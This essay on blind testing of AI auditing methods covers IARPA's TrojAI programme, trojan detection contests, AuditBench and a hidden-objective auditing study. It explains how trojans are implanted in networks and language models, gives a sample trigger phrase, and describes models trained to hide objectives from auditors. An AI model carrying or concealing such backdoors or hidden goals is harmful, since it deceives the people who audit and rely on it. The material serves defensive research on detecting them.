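The blind injection tested the members' judgement as well as their software, because they could not relax or dismiss the signal as a drill. In an earlier exercise they had noticed a planted signal but considered it too weak to claim as a detection. Blind injection still has the weakness that Harry Collins saw in calibration, since the false wave came from the same theory that the searchers used to decide what to look for. It also created extra work when the first real wave arrived in September 2015, because many members suspected another test and the collaboration had to establish that nobody had planted it.

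An AI company could do something similar by training a secret tendency into one of the models that its auditors routinely examine. Anthropic came close in 2025, when it trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. But there was only one model and the teams knew they were looking for something, whereas in a true blind injection they would also have had to decide whether there was anything to find.

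### Fixing the analysis in advance

Leading medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before it starts, partly so that unwelcome results can't go unreported. Preregistration also prevents people from choosing the analysis that gives the most attractive answer. For the thousands of IOI analyses in *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale wrote two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome, and kept a dated log of every departure from the plan. But preregistration can't improve a bad plan. The registered comparison with random circuits was misleading because it ignored circuit size, which became clear only in a later breakdown of the results.

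Preregistration is also weaker when researchers have already seen the data. So much has been published about IOI in GPT-2 small that anyone planning a new analysis already knows roughly what to expect.

### TrojAI

The closest thing to a blind comparison of laboratories that examine neural networks is TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began work in 2020, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) gives its final assessment. A *trojan* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*. For example, a network that recognises traffic signs might misread one type of sign if the sign has a red polygon on it.

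NIST led the testing and, with its partners, made 19,264 networks in 27 sets. About half had trojans. The networks classified images or text, detected malware or played simple games, and the last sets included large language models. To implant a trojan, the testers usually added the trigger to some training examples and changed the correct answers for those examples. In many of the image networks, they also put triggers on the wrong type of sign and left the answers unchanged, so that the network would learn the exact rule instead of reacting to any polygon.

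In each round, teams received a public set of networks to learn from and then submitted a program to estimate the probability that a network contained a trojan. NIST ran each program on hidden networks, using isolated machines with no internet connection. It kept back a further *holdout* set to check whether teams had tuned their programs to the hidden test set through repeated submissions.

The main measure of success was the *AUC*, the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen trojaned network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are some of the best results for *trigger inversion*, a family of methods that try to reconstruct the trigger:

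| Round | Hidden test networks | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment of texts, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

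The perfect score in the last row is only weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. If six of the 12 models were clean, a program that raised no false alarms on them could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence.

A high AUC also does not mean that the stated probabilities are reliable. NIST at first ranked programs by *cross-entropy*, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% for every network gives 0.69. In August 2020 one team had an AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but a cross-entropy of 6.19. The programme later made AUC its main measure because teams were spending so much effort on adjusting their probabilities. AUC is reasonable for ranking methods, but it does not give an auditor the reliable probability or tested threshold needed to judge a single model.

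Reese and colleagues conclude that people can reduce the threat from trojans but can't yet be sure of removing one completely. Despite the perfect score, they call large language models a "security crisis" and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them. The language models in that round had unusually simple trojans, in which a fixed phrase produced a fixed response. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". A model that had seen this phrase many times while the trojan was being implanted would complete "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer", which made the trojan easy to find.

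### Did the winners use interpretability?

TrojAI's teams settled on two main approaches. In *weight analysis*, a program calculates statistics of a network's weights, and a classifier trained on known examples uses these statistics to classify the weights as suspicious or not. This method examines the network's internals but usually doesn't show what the suspicious weights do.

Trigger inversion produces something closer to an explanation, because a candidate trigger is a specific claim that anyone can test. But it describes what the network responds to, not how it responds. BAIT, which came first in both language-model detection rounds, needs only the model's output probabilities, so its developers could also test it on closed models from OpenAI. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible first token of the hidden response. It appends each one to several ordinary prompts and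 checks whether the model continues in the same way with high probability after all of them.

The rules favoured such methods. NIST did not send out the hidden networks, partly to prevent people from solving the problem by hand, and this excluded any method that relies on a researcher's interpretation. The AUC also did not measure whether a method identified the trigger. TrojAI was therefore a blind test of detectors, not of explanations. The evaluators tried some interpretability methods themselves and found that probes could detect trojans in language models, but that sparse autoencoders had trouble isolating them without labelled examples.

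### Public contests

Several public contests used similar models. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the NeurIPS 2022 conference, entrants had to identify trojaned image classifiers. In one track they also had to work out properties of the trojan, such as the class it caused the network to choose. In another they had to build trojans that detectors would miss.

Stephen Casper and colleagues ran a contest in 2024 much closer to interpretability. Entrants developed methods for visualising what a trojaned image network had learned, and crowd workers tried to identify the triggers from the pictures. The crowd workers were blind to the triggers, but the entrants could know most of them because they were public. The entries set a new record on the benchmark, though the organisers concluded that helping people diagnose trojans reliably was still difficult.

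The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge switched to language models. Entrants received the hidden responses and had to find the triggers that the organisers had planted to produce them. They found many texts that produced the right response, but few were the planted triggers. Scoring against a key that lists only the planted triggers would count the others as wrong, even though each one exposes a real fault in the model.

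### Counting false alarms

Suppose a method finds 80% of implanted behaviours and also flags 20% of clean models. How far we should trust its alarms depends on how common the behaviour is. For 1,000 models:

| Affected models | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 10 | 8 | 198 | 4% |

The first row has about the same share of affected models as TrojAI. If only one model in ten is affected, more than two-thirds of the same method's alarms are false. For 90% of its alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 1%. An organiser would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm to establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

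AuditBench can't provide a false-alarm rate because it has no clean models and the AI investigator knows there is a behaviour to find. The investigator would presumably make ten guesses about a clean model if asked to.

Clean models can also have faults. TrojAI's evaluators found that ordinary training can produce "natural trojans", such as a network that relies on grass to recognise a cow. Detectors sometimes flagged these networks, and the scoring counted that as a mistake. This is correct for a test of whether someone has sabotaged a model, but a test of whether the model is safe would need a separate category for faults that nobody planted.

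### Learning how the organisers build models

In all these tests, contestants may learn to recognise the organisers' methods instead of the hidden behaviour. In TrojAI's image round of February 2021, several programs did better on the public networks than on the hidden ones, as expected. They did not do noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions seem to have revealed little about the test set.

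That check can't resolve the objection because NIST built both hidden sets the same way. A better test is to run programs on networks from other rounds. When the evaluators did this for three image rounds, one team's programs did well on the round they were written for and poorly on the other two. Another team's later programs transferred better. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that detectors easily adapted to the details of a particular round and many were sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate.

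The objection is therefore largely right about TrojAI and may also apply to AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of AuditBench's models, all of which had been trained against admissions by the supervised method. The tools that use activations later helped only on models trained that way.

Organisers can make this harder by using several unrelated ways of implanting a behaviour and keeping at least one out of the public examples. They could also let some groups build models for others to examine, as the 2022 contest did. If the affected models have had extra training, the clean models should get the same amount on harmless material, just as patients in a control group get a placebo. Otherwise a tool could get a perfect score by detecting only the extra training.

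### What a comparison between laboratories still needs

Someone other than the participants has to make the models. NIST made them for TrojAI, but Sheshadri and colleagues built both the models and the tools in AuditBench. Arad and colleagues kept some questions private in their competition, but this concealed less, because everyone still knew which model and task they were studying, and two of the organisers also co-wrote an entry.

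The maker would have to include enough clean models and ask each group for more than a yes or no. A group could report whether it found a hidden behaviour, what triggers it, which components carry it out, and how confident it is in each answer. The maker could then score detection and explanation separately. Researchers could work by hand as long as they did not know which models were clean.

The organisers should also announce at the start when they will release the key. Every group would have to submit its final answers and a description of its method before that date. Once the key was released, everyone could check the scores and look for mistakes in the key, including any planted behaviour that failed to take hold. A leaderboard that stays open indefinitely can't allow this, because publishing the key would end the test. A fixed release date requires new models for every round, but it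 also prevents organisers from withholding the key to hide embarrassing results.
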